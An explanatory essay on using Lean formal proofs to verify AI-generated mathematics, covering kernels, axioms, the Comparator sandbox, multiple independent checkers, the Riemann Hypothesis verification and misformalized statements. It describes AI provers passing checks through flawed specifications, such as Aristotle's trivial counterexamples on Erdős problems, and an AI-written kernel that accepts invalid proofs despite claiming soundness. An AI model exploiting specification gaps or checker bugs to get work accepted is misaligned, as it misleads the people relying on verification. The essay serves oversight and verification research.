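# Requiring AI outputs in formats that machines can verify and spot-check

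## What does it mean to ask an AI for a checkable answer?

A machine-checkable answer includes enough formal detail for a simple computer program to confirm it. For a mathematical claim, that detail is a formal proof, written in a strict artificial language with every step spelled out so that nothing depends on a reader's judgement. Programs that check such proofs are older than today's AI systems, and mathematicians and software engineers built them for their own purposes. The idea for AI is to accept a system's theorem, program or plan only if it comes with a proof, so that people can rely on the checker where they can't rely on their own reading.

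Human readers already can't keep up with AI-written mathematics. In February 2026, when there were only ten research problems to judge, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. On October 6th it announced solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems, in more than 700 AI-written papers, many over 100 pages long. Only 127 of the problems came with formal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, as a mathematician notes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the proof itself. The committee of physicists in charge of the release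 "would like to be convinced that it is correct" first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Some arguments are too long for any person to check. On November 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, without an ordinary paper setting out the argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the code as too much for any human to digest. Reading one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself does not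 yet understand all the arguments in it. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library were able to vouch for the proof a day after the announcement only because a computer had checked it.

Mathematicians had trouble checking some proofs even before AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with heavy computer calculation. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees could not certify the whole proof after years of review, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. Mathematicians cannot verify every result they build on, so they usually trust authors they know and journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this the "trust bottleneck". A model that produces hundreds of papers in a few weeks has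 no comparable reputation for mathematicians to rely on.

### The two steps

In the first step of the proposal, the AI gives its result as a formal statement with a formal proof, and a program checks the entire proof and accepts or rejects it. In the second, software re-encodes the proof in a redundant form, so that a verifier that reads a few randomly chosen places will probably catch any attempt to prove something false. The second step is meant for a weak verifier, one with far less computing power or skill than the system whose work it checks. Sampling the original text would not be enough, because a single false line can ruin a proof, and almost any spot check would miss one false line among 17 million.

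The two steps can be done separately. The Riemann proof went through only the first, since computers processed all of it and no encoding was needed. Someone other than the AI's developer can add the encoding later, and the theory behind it covers many kinds of computation besides proof checking. The encoding does require a formal input, because no fixed rule determines whether a sampled passage of an English argument is right or wrong. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes of an MIT lecture, mentions early attempts to combine formal proofs with short cryptographic ones, which are related to the sampling idea. A system named zkPi converts Lean theorems into proofs that convince a verifier without revealing the argument. The Ix project, still at a very early stage, aims to cover all of Lean's main library with a proof of about one kilobyte that a computer could check in under a tenth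 of a second.

### One theorem, from English to Lean

The sum of two even numbers is even. Trying a few pairs illustrates the pattern, but a proof covers all pairs, and in English it is short. If *m* and *n* are even, then *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number, so it is even.

Here is the same thing in Lean:

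```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number *n* as even when there is some *k* with *n* = 2*k*, but it doesn't prove anything. `Prop` is short for proposition, a statement that is either true or false. `IsEven 6` and `IsEven 7` are both propositions, but only `IsEven 6` has a proof.

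The next two lines, up to the `:=`, are the formal statement of the theorem. Given any natural numbers *m* and *n*, a proof `hm` that *m* is even and a proof `hn` that *n* is even, the sum *m* + *n* is even. Everything after the word `by` is the proof. Its first two lines unpack the assumptions, giving a number *a* with *m* = 2*a* and a number *b* with *n* = 2*b*. The last line gives *a* + *b* as the number that the definition requires and proves that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*) by substituting for *m* and then *n*, and then applying the rule for multiplying out a bracket, called `Nat.mul_add` in Lean.

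That last rule is also a theorem, but this proof doesn't need to prove it again because it is in a library of results that Lean has already checked. For anything beyond elementary arithmetic, people writing proofs mostly use Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers have built over years. Freer and Subramanian report that in March 2026 it contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. Every theorem in the library ultimately depends on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and on the built-in rules of Lean's logic. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, and a one-line command lists the axioms that any given theorem uses.

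An author who is stuck can write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean still processes the file, but with a warning, and other work can build on the unproved claim as if it were settled. The command that lists axioms also shows that a proof is missing.

What does the checker do with these lines? Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. A proof that *m* is even is a package with two things in it, a number *a* and a proof that *m* = 2*a*. So a proof of the theorem amounts to a small program that takes two such packages and returns a third. The commands after `by` are instructions for building that program. Once Lean has built it, a small component called the kernel works out what type it has and compares this type with the statement. If they match, the kernel accepts. (How much an acceptance is worth depends on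 the kernel and on how people run it.)

Suppose the author had offered *a* × *b* instead of *a* + *b*. The required equation would then be *m* + *n* = 2*ab*, which is false when *m* and *n* are both 2, so no valid steps could prove it and Lean would report an error at that line. In *Lean*, its creator, de Moura (2026), shows audiences a simpler example of the same kind of error, in which someone tries to prove that 3 is odd by offering 2 as the witness. The proof fails because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, not 3. Such an error invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the theorem is false, and 3 is still odd.

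### Why checking is easier than finding

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it was written by a student, a search program, or a language model on its thousandth attempt. Freer and Subramanian conclude that an AI's search for a proof can therefore be as complicated and unreliable as one likes, and confidence in the result stays high as long as the kernel accepts it. This makes formal proof attractive for supervising systems that people do not trust.

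Finding a proof takes invention because an unfinished proof usually allows many next moves, most of which lead nowhere, and the useful one may depend on an intermediate claim that isn't in the theorem. Even in the toy example, somebody had to think of *a* + *b*. The checker is given all the steps and only has to check them. The Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme case. It was open for 167 years, and Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on their proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese repost of news coverage, reports that two independently developed checkers accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and about 3 minutes.

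Computer scientists use the word certificate for extra data that makes an answer easy to check. The factors of a large number are a simpler example than a Lean proof. In 1644, Marin Mersenne listed 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 as a prime. Frank Nelson Cole showed in 1903 that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this with one long multiplication, without knowing how Cole found the factors or trusting him.

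Factors certify one narrow kind of claim. A formal proof can certify any claim that Lean can express and that has a proof, but this generality makes the certificate longer, which is why the second step is of interest. Freer and Subramanian point out that whether a proof exists and whether it can be found are separate questions. Anyone who insists on certificates will therefore reject some true answers because the AI could not find a proof.

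### Checking the question

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), written in April, some months before the flood of results, turned this asymmetry into an argument about supervising AI. Miranda begins with a worry among colleagues in his lab that models generate text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim and trust. One colleague had noticed students who were sure they had found something but could not explain why. Miranda shares the worry but thinks it treats checking as a single task. In mathematics the task can be divided, and he proposes letting the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The claim fits on one line, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. If the AI delivers the proof in Lean, the kernel checks it, and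 a person has to confirm only that the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem.

Miranda presents this as a form of scalable oversight, which researchers define as methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. A postscript to the essay applies it to a geometry result that an OpenAI model produced in May. Miranda admits that he does not understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He takes this as a reason to formalize such arguments, since experts will not be able to read them as fast as they are produced.

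How much reading a person saves depends on how much longer the answer is than the question. For the even numbers, the person saves nothing, because the definition and statement take up three lines and so does the proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the person reads a short statement and the definitions it relies on instead of 17 million lines.

The person gives up the understanding that used to come with reading a proof. Miranda accepts this loss and says the human should hold "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions" in mind and can let the rest go. Many mathematicians would consider the loss too great in their own field. The experts in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought OpenAI's 166-page proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was probably correct but, for the moment, almost uninformative. The mathematician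 Alex Kontorovich says in the Simons Foundation's article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but people still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting. Somebody who only needs to rely on a result loses less, because the result just has to be true.

The argument assumes that the question can be stated formally. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, including love, could be expressed in a sufficiently rich mathematical language. That may be true in principle, but a language that can express a definition of a good relationship or a safe plan does not supply one. People agree on what an even number is, but they may define these things differently, and no kernel could determine which definition is right. Miranda also mentions Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof, and suggests that it might not matter if reality is continuous. That reply seems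 weak, because the theorem applies to formal systems that contain arithmetic, including Lean, whether or not reality is continuous. In practice, failing to find proofs that exist is probably a bigger problem than unprovable truths.

He also assumes that the human can read the formal question. Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and the toy example shows why. If the definition had been *n* = *k* instead of *n* = 2*k*, every number would count as even, and Lean would still accept the theorem. De Moura also leaves this part to people. AI may soon draft the specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved or what a program must do, but someone still has to read it and confirm that it is what they meant.

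The Riemann Hypothesis was close to the best case for a checkable answer. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written the formal statement for Mathlib well before the AI-assisted proof existed. The statement was public, and these specialists had no part in the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version. New results seldom come with a formal statement that others have prepared. When OpenAI released ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs in August, it said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its own staff had helped with the formalization. By the count in a company blog post, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a reader who wanted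 to check the translation had to go through twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But the file that listed the twelve statements gave their review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

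## What has been established when a proof checker accepts a proof?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, this establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, under the definitions in that file and the files it imports. The axioms could be false, the definitions could differ from what people usually mean by the same words, and the theorem could be useless. The proof could also be badly written, since the kernel applies the same rules however clumsy the proof is. Critics complained about the quality of the Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis, and Alpöge conceded that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He thinks much of the material could turn out to be unnecessary.

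### How the kernel checks a proof

A Lean proof is a piece of data, and the theorem is its type. To check the proof, the kernel works out its type from the inside outwards, with a fixed rule for each way of building a larger piece from smaller ones. The most important rule covers applying a function. If *f* turns anything of type *A* into something of type *B*, and *a* has type *A*, then *f* applied to *a* has type *B*. When *A* and *B* are propositions, *f* is a proof that *A* implies *B* and *a* is a proof of *A*, so the rule amounts to inferring *B* from "if *A* then *B*" and *A*. Another rule handles claims about every number. The kernel takes an arbitrary *m* and checks the rest of the argument, assuming only that *m* is a number. Once it has a type for the whole proof, it compares that type with the theorem.

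The two don't have to match letter for letter. In the example about even numbers, the theorem states `IsEven (m + n)`, but the proof supplies a number *a* + *b* and a proof that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). The kernel has to replace `IsEven` with its definition to check that these match. It can also replace 2 + 2 with 4 by doing the addition. Two expressions count as the same if steps like these turn them into the same expression, and the kernel carries out as many steps as it needs to check this.

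This is why a short proof can take a long time to check. Lean has a command, `decide`, that proves a claim by evaluating it. An author could type that one word to prove that a number has no divisors in some range, and the kernel would do all the divisions.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and times proof checkers, has examples of how far time and length can come apart. Lean's official kernel needs 0.38 seconds for a 3.6 MB file from Lean's core library. Two other test files are 1.2 MB each and belong to the same family, yet one takes 2.7 seconds and the other 35.5. The checker's strategy matters too. On one file of only 111 KB, the official kernel takes 14 seconds, while a kernel named nano-lean is about 11,000 times faster. (The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions the processor carries out, so they measure work and not the speed of a particular computer.)

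### What is left to trust

Anyone who relies on Lean's acceptance of a proof is trusting Lean's logic, because if its rules allowed a proof of a contradiction, they would allow a proof of anything. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites Carneiro's earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, is consistent together with the assumption that there are some finite number of "inaccessible" sets. These sets are so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Nobody can prove that such a theory is consistent without assuming something at least as strong, but a mathematician who already accepts the theory has no extra reason to doubt that Lean's logic is consistent.

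The first of the three standard axioms, `propext`, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes different objects equal when a construction treats them as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any nonempty collection, even if nobody can say which member it is. It's the most debatable of the three because some mathematicians want every existence proof to provide an example, though most use this kind of reasoning without hesitation.

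The kernel is also a program, and proof checkers have had bugs. The operating system and processor it runs on could introduce errors too. Finally, Lean loads definitions and theorems from files it compiled earlier and normally treats them as already checked. If those files don't contain what they appear to contain, a valid proof built on them may be worthless.

How much of this matters in practice depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. That seems right even if the AI has no bad intentions, because a system that tries thousands of ways to get an acceptance may happen to find one that isn't a proof, and without a reviewer nobody would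 notice.

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

In everyday use, Lean's editor puts a double blue tick next to a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick is good enough for an honest author who wants to catch slips. But it covers only that proof, and the proof may use an earlier result that somebody left unfinished:

```lean
theorem gap : 1 = 2 := sorry
theorem result : 1 = 2 := gap

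#print axioms result
-- 'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean gives a warning for `gap` but not for `result`, whose own proof is complete. The `#print axioms` command checks everything `result` depends on and finds `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean puts in place of every missing proof. It also finds any axiom the author has added there, which could be the theorem itself under another name.

The same command shows whether a proof depends on `Lean.trustCompiler`. This axiom appears when an author has Lean run a long calculation as compiled code instead of leaving it to the kernel. This is faster, but it means trusting the compiler too. According to the Lean Language Reference, the separate checking tools described below can't check such a proof because they don't have access to the compiler.

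A stricter check is to run lean4checker, which reads the compiled files and puts every definition and proof in them through the kernel again. This catches code that tries to add a theorem without having the kernel check it, as well as bugs in how Lean tracks accepted results. It still assumes that the compiled files are in the right format.

Replaying a proof also comes too late if compiling it has already let an attacker's code take over the computer, because no later check on that computer can be trusted. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and compiling a Lean project runs code from that project. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023), a note for people who want to check a Lean proof about error correction, warns that malicious code anywhere in the project or in Lean itself can spoil the verification or destroy files.

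Comparator is a tool for this situation. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, originally built it to judge AI systems in mathematics competitions. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works. The person who wants a theorem proved writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` where the proof should be. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a solution file with the same statement and the proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system where code can do little harm, and exports the results as plain data.

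It then checks that the statement and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only the axioms the challenger has permitted, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof. The solution can no longer run code at this stage because only data remains.

Checking the definitions matters because a solution could include a theorem with the right name and wording but its own definition of one of the words. Comparator would reject that solution, but it can't check whether the challenge file itself expresses what the challenger meant.

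Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand. The kernel must also be correct, but the user can weaken this condition by turning on nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, so that a false proof would have to get past both kernels.

Comparator can't judge a challenge alone when part of the problem is to fill in a definition the challenger left blank, so someone has to look at the answer. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge that asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The challenger hopes for the answer "true" or "false", with a proof, but Comparator would also accept the Riemann Hypothesis itself, since it is equivalent to itself.

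### More than one kernel

Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times explains. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, presented in 2024, was the first complete checker for Lean 4, the current version, apart from the official kernel. It was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of Mathlib.

By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of each other. Rust was the most common language, with 13 checkers, and the rest were written in languages including Haskell, COBOL and TeX, a typesetting language. The Arena tested each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel got all of these right. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

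One of the nine is a kernel that an AI agent wrote by itself, using Anthropic's Claude Code. It accepts two invalid proofs, according to the results in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, although its description calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". So a second kernel is useful only if it's good and separate from the first, because kernels that share code can share bugs. The description of a Rust kernel in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* explicitly calls it "Not a nanoda fork".

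Accepting an invalid proof is a more serious error than rejecting a valid one, because it defeats the purpose of checking. A wrong rejection wastes somebody's time, but another checker can correct it. Lean4Lean wrongly rejects seven of the valid proofs and accepts none of the invalid ones.

A checker can pass 97 tests and still accept the next invalid proof, so ruling that out requires a proof about the checker itself. Carneiro gave this as a reason for writing his checker in Lean, where a program and a proof about it can be in the same language. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a finished proof of this kind. According to the joint statement by Lean's developers and users, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the proof establishes "relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof".

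This is stronger than agreement among kernels. If Lean's logic had a flaw, correct kernels would all accept a proof that exploited it, because they all follow the same rules. The proof about con-leche and con-ron rules that out too, provided the set theory is consistent. In the Arena, both checkers return no verdict on six of the valid proofs and three of the invalid ones, and they are right about all the others.

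Even if a checker has been proved sound, people still have to trust other programs and the hardware. The soundness proof is itself a formal proof, so another program had to check it, and a person has to read its statement to know what it covers. A compiler has to turn the checker into machine instructions, and a processor has to carry them out. People can't eliminate the need to trust a processor, but they can run the checks on different machines.

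### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

All of these safeguards came into use within about a day of Alpöge's release on November 20th. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics. Its five main theorems cover the Riemann Hypothesis and the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of Riemann's zeta function. They don't cover the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

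(Some news reports also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge has since said that the figure was a joke and apologized for the confusion.)

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. The table combines the results in his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) with later reports.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
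| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare Mathlib and its dependencies with the official copies | All 8,700 compiled files identical |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted in about 3 min 15 s |
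| lean4lean, on every module | Accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |
| con-leche's comparison mode | All five theorems match the challenge file |
| Official kernel, on the full export | Still running in Sutherland's log on November 22nd |

The list of axioms rules out the simplest ways of cheating. Lean's core contains 15 axioms, including the one that stands in for missing proofs, and Sutherland found that the library had added none. The five theorems use only three of the 15, so none of them depends on an unfinished proof or on compiled calculations. The comparison with the official Mathlib files is just as important, because those files define the zeta function. If anyone had changed that definition, the theorem could have meant something different with the same wording.

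Con-leche may have needed so much less time than nanoda mostly because it used several processors at once. The Lean Kernel Arena, whose figures exclude any gain from doing so, lists almost equal times for the two on all of Mathlib, 17 minutes for con-leche and 16 for nanoda.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced their verdict on November 21st. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied four criteria: the statement must be correct, the library must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. The criteria came from a blog post of November 12th, eight days before the proof was released, so nobody had chosen them to suit it.

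For the third criterion, members of the community wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib's version essentially says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had already examined this version. Two tools, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, matched Alpöge's theorem to the file.

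On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* said that checking the stated theorem and looking for hidden assumptions could take weeks. It took a day because computers did nearly all of the work and people had already finished their share.

The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Sutherland's log showed this check still running a day later, along with an end-to-end check. The two accounts are compatible if somebody else's run had finished first, since many people were checking the proof in parallel. The official kernel had already accepted every module separately, but Sutherland still lacked a finished run of it on the full export, a file of pure data that no code in the library could interfere with.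 Nanoda and con-leche had both accepted that export on the first day.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so the same company's AI helped both to find the proof and to test it. This would be a good reason for doubt if his log were the only evidence, but the commands are public, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science reports. An undetected error would have to have affected all of these people's machines in the same way, or be present in several separately written kernels, including two with proofs of their own soundness. That is hard to believe, so the communities' "full confidence" in the proof seems justified.

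The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on its website on November 22nd, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute has its own conditions about publication and acceptance by mathematicians, and a kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't satisfy them. Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the proof's methods for colleagues who want to know why the theorem is true.

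## How can a proved formal statement differ from what was meant?

Most theorems that an AI delivers, unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, have no formal statement that specialists examined in advance. The kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, so a proof can pass even when that statement differs from the intended one. This difference is called a specification gap. The risk is greatest when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. As *Beyond Compilation* (2026) explains, Lean then certifies the theorem that the model wrote, even if the user meant a different one.

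A wrong statement may be too weak, so that its proof establishes less than people wanted. It may be too strong, claiming more than anyone meant, and then it is often false. Or it may be empty, so that it is true whether or not its apparent claim is. Weak and empty statements do the most harm because they are easy to prove. The kernel will reject every attempted proof of a false statement, and somebody will probably look into why. But a false statement can still mislead when an AI is allowed to disprove it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, states open problems in Lean and asks models to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a badly stated conjecture could give a model an easy disproof.

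### Mistakes that Lean accepts

An impossible hypothesis, or assumption, makes a theorem empty:

```lean
theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

A theorem stating that every natural number below 0 equals its successor is true, because no natural number is below 0. Any other conclusion about those numbers would also be true. The problem is easy to spot here but harder to spot in a long statement, where two hypotheses may each look reasonable and still contradict each other.

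Conventional values cause a different kind of mistake. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so library authors pick a value where ordinary mathematics has none:

```lean
example : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (3 : Nat) / 2 = 1 := rfl
example : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The last line claims that some fraction has a reciprocal of zero. That's false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts 0 as an example because it defines 1/0 as 0, so the formal statement is too weak. Such conventions can also make a statement too strong. The rule that *x* − *y* + *y* = *x* fails for natural numbers in Lean, where 2 − 3 is 0 and so 2 − 3 + 3 is 3.

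*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI that formalizes an equation about 3/2 without specifying the type of number. Lean defaults to natural numbers, so 3/2 becomes 1. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating the steps into Lean. In a trial, one student similarly opened the code behind a verified step and found that it held only because both sides equaled 0.

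Quantifiers, the words "for every" and "there is", are easy to put in the wrong order. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval with its endpoints, reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. These are the intended conclusion and a swapped version:

```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x   -- one x beats every y
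∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x   -- each y has some x
```

Choosing *x* = *y* proves the second version for every function, continuous or not, so it is far too weak. The other faulty version has the right conclusion but omits the condition that the set is nonempty. This makes it too strong, because an empty set has no point at which a function could be largest.

Even Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has a mild quantifier problem. It shows that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a 2017 observation that the constant *c* may differ between packings in Hales's version, while the intended statement has a single *c* for all packings. The formal statement is therefore too weak as a claim about finite balls. But for any one packing, *c*/*r* tends to zero as the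 ball grows, so the bound on its overall density still holds.

Finally, a definition can fail to capture its concept:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem one_isPrime : IsPrime 1 :=
  fun d hd => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp hd)
```

At a glance, many people would accept a definition that calls a number prime if nothing divides it except 1 and itself, but it makes 1 a prime. This can make a theorem stronger or weaker than intended, depending on where the word "prime" appears. "Every prime is at least 2" becomes too strong, and false, because it now covers 1 as well. "There is a prime below 2" becomes too weak, and provable, because 1 satisfies it.

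Such mistakes occur in practice. The mathematician Boris Alexeev spent part of 2025 formalizing problems posed by Paul Erdős, with help from Aristotle, an AI prover made by the startup Harmonic. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, he calls misformalization "a big issue" and says it was more frequent than he had expected. The formal version of problem 480 required *m* to be nonzero where its author had meant *n*, and Aristotle used this mistake and a conventional value to produce a counterexample. For problem 56, mathematicians had found a real counterexample in 1994 with a parameter of 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters around 2, because one of the conjecture's hypotheses had never been written down. Alexeev added the hypothesis and formalized the original proof, making an off-by-one error in the process.

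### Erdős problem 124

At the end of November 2025, Alexeev left Aristotle running overnight on several open problems, and by morning it had a proof of number 124. The problem concerns sets of number bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of one number per base, each with only 0s and 1s as its digits in that base. Aristotle proved that the answer is yes for every such set.

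Erdős asked this version in 1997. A year earlier, he and three co-authors had asked a harder one. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in the company's public collection of formalized conjectures, now states both. In the 1996 version, the bases can't all share a common factor, and the last *k* digits of each number must be 0, for some *k* of at least 1. The digit condition rules out the number 1 as a building block, which the later version allows. Alexeev wrote in December 2025 that the 1996 conjecture still appeared to be open.

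The mathematician Terence Tao explained in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed this until Aristotle found a proof. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, confirmed there that the proof was correct. He said the problem was about as hard as a mathematics competition problem and that he had never seriously tried it. Erdős may have been thinking of the hard version and written it down incorrectly, though Bloom called this "pure speculation".

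In this case, an AI proved an easier statement than the one probably intended. Neither the AI nor Lean was at fault, because the error was already in the English text. Comparing the Lean statement with that text would therefore not have exposed it. Bloom has had to deal with this problem throughout his list. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

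### Testing a statement

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches what somebody meant. A mechanical comparison needs two formal texts, so someone would first have to formalize the intention, and the same question would then arise about that formalization. They conclude that a person eventually has to judge whether some formal text means what people want it to mean. They take the core of this argument from a 1988 paper by James Fetzer on verifying computer programs. The argument shows that no proof can settle whether a statement is faithful, but not that a person must always do the judging, since a language model can compare English with Lean directly, as a human reader does. Experiments are needed to measure how well models do this.

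Compiling is the weakest test of whether a formal statement matches what was meant. *Beyond Compilation* evaluated eight systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean. The paper's own system produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% met the paper's standard of faithfulness. All eight systems had a gap between these two rates, ranging from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points, and real translation errors accounted for most of the gap in seven of them.

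In back-translation, a model translates the Lean statement into English, and someone compares the result with the original. This person doesn't need to know Lean, but the model may hide a mistake by writing the likely statement instead of the actual one. A model can also compare the Lean statement with the original directly. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested current models on this task and included cases with too little context for anyone to decide. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified only 28.2% of these cases and Anthropic's Opus 5 only 2.4%, though they scored 96.9% and 94.9% on the matching cases with full context.

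Testing a definition on known cases is easy, and anyone who tried `IsPrime` on 1 would find the mistake. Running a prover on a whole statement can also help, as Aristotle's trivial counterexamples did for Alexeev. But a few cases can't cover everything, and many research definitions concern infinite objects that nobody can simply compute. The test also has to allow for claims that are meant to be false. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that faithfulness applies to invalid claims too, so an AI that quietly repairs an error while translating has failed.

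A stronger check is to prove facts that should follow from a definition if it's right. For example, a definition of "prime" can be tested by proving that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. When Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, asked the Lean community how it should specify the theorems that people claim to have proved, Joseph Myers replied that definitions may need supporting results to show that they are correct. This approach catches only errors that affect a fact someone thought to prove.

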